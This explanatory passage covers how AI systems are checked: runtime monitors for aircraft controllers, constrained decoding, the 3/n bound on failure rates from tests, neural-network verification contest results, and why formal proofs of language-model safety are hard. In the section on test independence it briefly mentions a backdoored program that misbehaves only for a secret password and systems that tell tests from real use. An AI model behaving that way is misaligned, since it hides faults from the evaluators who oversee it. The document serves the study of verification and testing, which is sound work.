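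Stopping also has to be harmless. Nobody can safely switch off an aircraft's controller in flight, so engineers sometimes pair a complicated controller with a simple one that they have verified. A monitor switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the aircraft back to safety. To choose that moment, engineers have to predict how the aircraft will respond to the simple controller, but not what the complicated one will do, so the complicated one could be a neural network that nobody understands.

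Developers use a similar method to control the format of a language model's output. If the output must be an order form, for example, software blocks, before each token is chosen, every token that would make it impossible to complete the text as a valid form. This guarantees that the text never breaks the format, whatever the model's weights are. However, the model may reach its length limit before it finishes the form, and a valid form may still order the wrong goods.

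### What a series of successful tests proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use. The chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. After n tests without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. If the rate were higher, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

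Three thousand successful tests thus support a failure rate of no more than one in a thousand. If exactly one of n tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. The calculation doesn't use the program's code, its size or any theorem about computability, so it applies equally to a thermostat and a large language model.

It takes an impractical amount of testing to support a claim that failures are very rare. Safety standards for aircraft often require catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. To support that with tests alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years on a single machine. Even a low rate can mean many failures if enough people use the system. Three million conversations without a failure support a limit of one failure in a million, which still allows a thousand failures in a billion conversations.

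The tests must also be independent and come from the same distribution as real use. A thousand rewordings of one question count for much less than a thousand separate questions. An attacker doesn't draw inputs at random, so a program that misbehaves only for one secret password would pass practically any series of random tests. The limit of 3/n would still be correct for ordinary users, but it wouldn't protect against somebody who knows the password. A system that can tell a test from real use also breaks the second condition, like the robots of Wiedermann and van Leeuwen that wait for the tester's verdict. After each update, the developer has to start counting again, unless there is some reason to think the change doesn't affect the result.

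### How much neural-network verifiers can prove

Every year, researchers compare tools that verify neural networks in a contest. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving that the required property held in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182. The contest's networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million.

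α,β-CROWN combines straight-line limits with splitting, much as in the small example above. It also adjusts the slopes of its lower limits. For the output ReLU(2x + 1) − 2x, we can replace the ReLU with any line a(2x + 1) in which a is between 0 and 1, because that line never rises above it. With a = 0, the output is at least −2, and with a = 1 it is at least 1, which is exact. The tool searches for good slopes throughout the network, and runs these calculations on graphics processors.

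The table also draws on the previous contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | the network recommends a suitable turn | 186 of 186 (2026) |
| Classifiers for images in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | small changes to the pixels don't alter the answer | 160 of 200 (2026) |
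| Image classifiers trained to be verifiable | not listed | same | 38 of 60 (2026) |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | same | 125 of 200 (2025) |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | changes to between one pixel and all of them don't alter the answer | 18 of 18 (2025) |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | slightly altered sentences stay in the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 (2025) |

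The collision-avoidance networks have 300 hidden neurons each, so checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs would mean about 2 × 10^90 cases. Each verification question is whether a network has a required property, such as turning the aircraft right if another approaches from the left. In early experiments, answering some of these questions took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. For 47 of them, the answer was a counterexample, which means the network lacked the property.

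Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every question about the largest network but failed on many about transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, partly because the designers of the transformer questions had removed those that a basic method could answer. The overall figure of 94% also depends on the choice of questions, and participants vote on which ones enter the main track, so the figure isn't the probability that a tool can verify a newly trained network. The best result in 2025 was 95%, but on a smaller selection of questions.

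Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, much as the designers of non-expanding networks make verification easier by restricting the weights. This often lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues include six image classifiers trained this way. One classified 83.5% of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66.0% of the images that the answer was right and would stay right if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. A wider version classified 85.4% correctly, but the tool could prove the same property for only 60.3%. With the wider network, the tool reached its limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14.3% of the images, so some of those images may also be provable.

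A verifier's answer is also only as reliable as the verifier. The contest organisers award 10 points for a right answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one, yet in 2026 the tool in fourth place had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one. Its developers had contributed 50 questions to the 2025 contest to test for such errors. Every property in these questions was false, but the counterexamples were hard to find. Two other tools reported 12 and 18 of the properties as proved.

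Some errors come from rounding, because verifiers usually reason about exact numbers but computers round them. The organisers found counterexamples that worked on one type of hardware and not on another. They hope to eventually require a checkable proof for every property that a tool reports as true, which would bring proof-carrying code to neural networks.

Tools that rely on sampling can be much less reliable. SobolBox evaluates a network at many points to look for the extremes of the network's output. It reports a property as true if it finds no violation there, and its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. In 2025, it missed violations at points it hadn't sampled, and the organisers judged 403 of its 1,031 answers to the questions about sentences wrong when they allowed for tiny rounding errors in counterexamples.

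AI can now write both proofs and competitive verifiers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used the coding tool Claude Code to create the verifier Vibecheck in two months. It came second in a competition for verifiers in 2026, solving 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers.

### From image classifiers to language models

A typical question in these contests is whether every input in a given region leads to an output that satisfies some stated inequalities. The claim that a language model behaves safely doesn't have that form. Albarghouthi notes that people use deep learning for tasks such as translation because they can't define those tasks mathematically, and concludes that a full proof of correctness is unrealistic there. Bollig makes the same point about recognising animals in pictures, since we probably wouldn't need the network if we had a formal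 definition of a dog. People can define narrower properties, such as robustness, or that a network which decides on loans ignores certain personal characteristics.

The sentence classifiers in the table are the closest the contest comes to testing chatbot safety. One detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other works on medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a row of numbers, which the test's designers reduced to 30, and the classifier takes these numbers as its input. The designers reworded a sentence in many ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points, and asked whether the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. In 2025, it did for 433 boxes and did not for 647.

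A proof for one of these boxes covers infinitely many points, most of which may correspond to no sentence. It doesn't cover a rewording whose point falls outside the box, and it assumes that the language model that produces the numbers works properly. A counterexample may also be a point that no sentence can produce.

Verifying the chatbot itself would be much harder. Even GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in the contest. A reply of 500 tokens also takes 500 runs, each depending on the earlier ones. If the model can use tools, its next input depends on files, websites and other programs, which the verifier would have to model too. Faster verifiers and computers may make the network's size less of a problem, but someone would still have to define safe behaviour.

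A developer can still ask precise questions about a language model. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request of 50 words, each with ten synonyms, and the software always picks the most likely token. To find out whether the model still refuses when any single word is replaced, the developer needs only 500 runs and no verifier. If any number of words may change, there are about 10^52 versions, and a verifier would have to check them in large groups, as the contest's tools do with images. A proof would guarantee a refusal for all these versions of the request, but the same request in another language would need a new proof.
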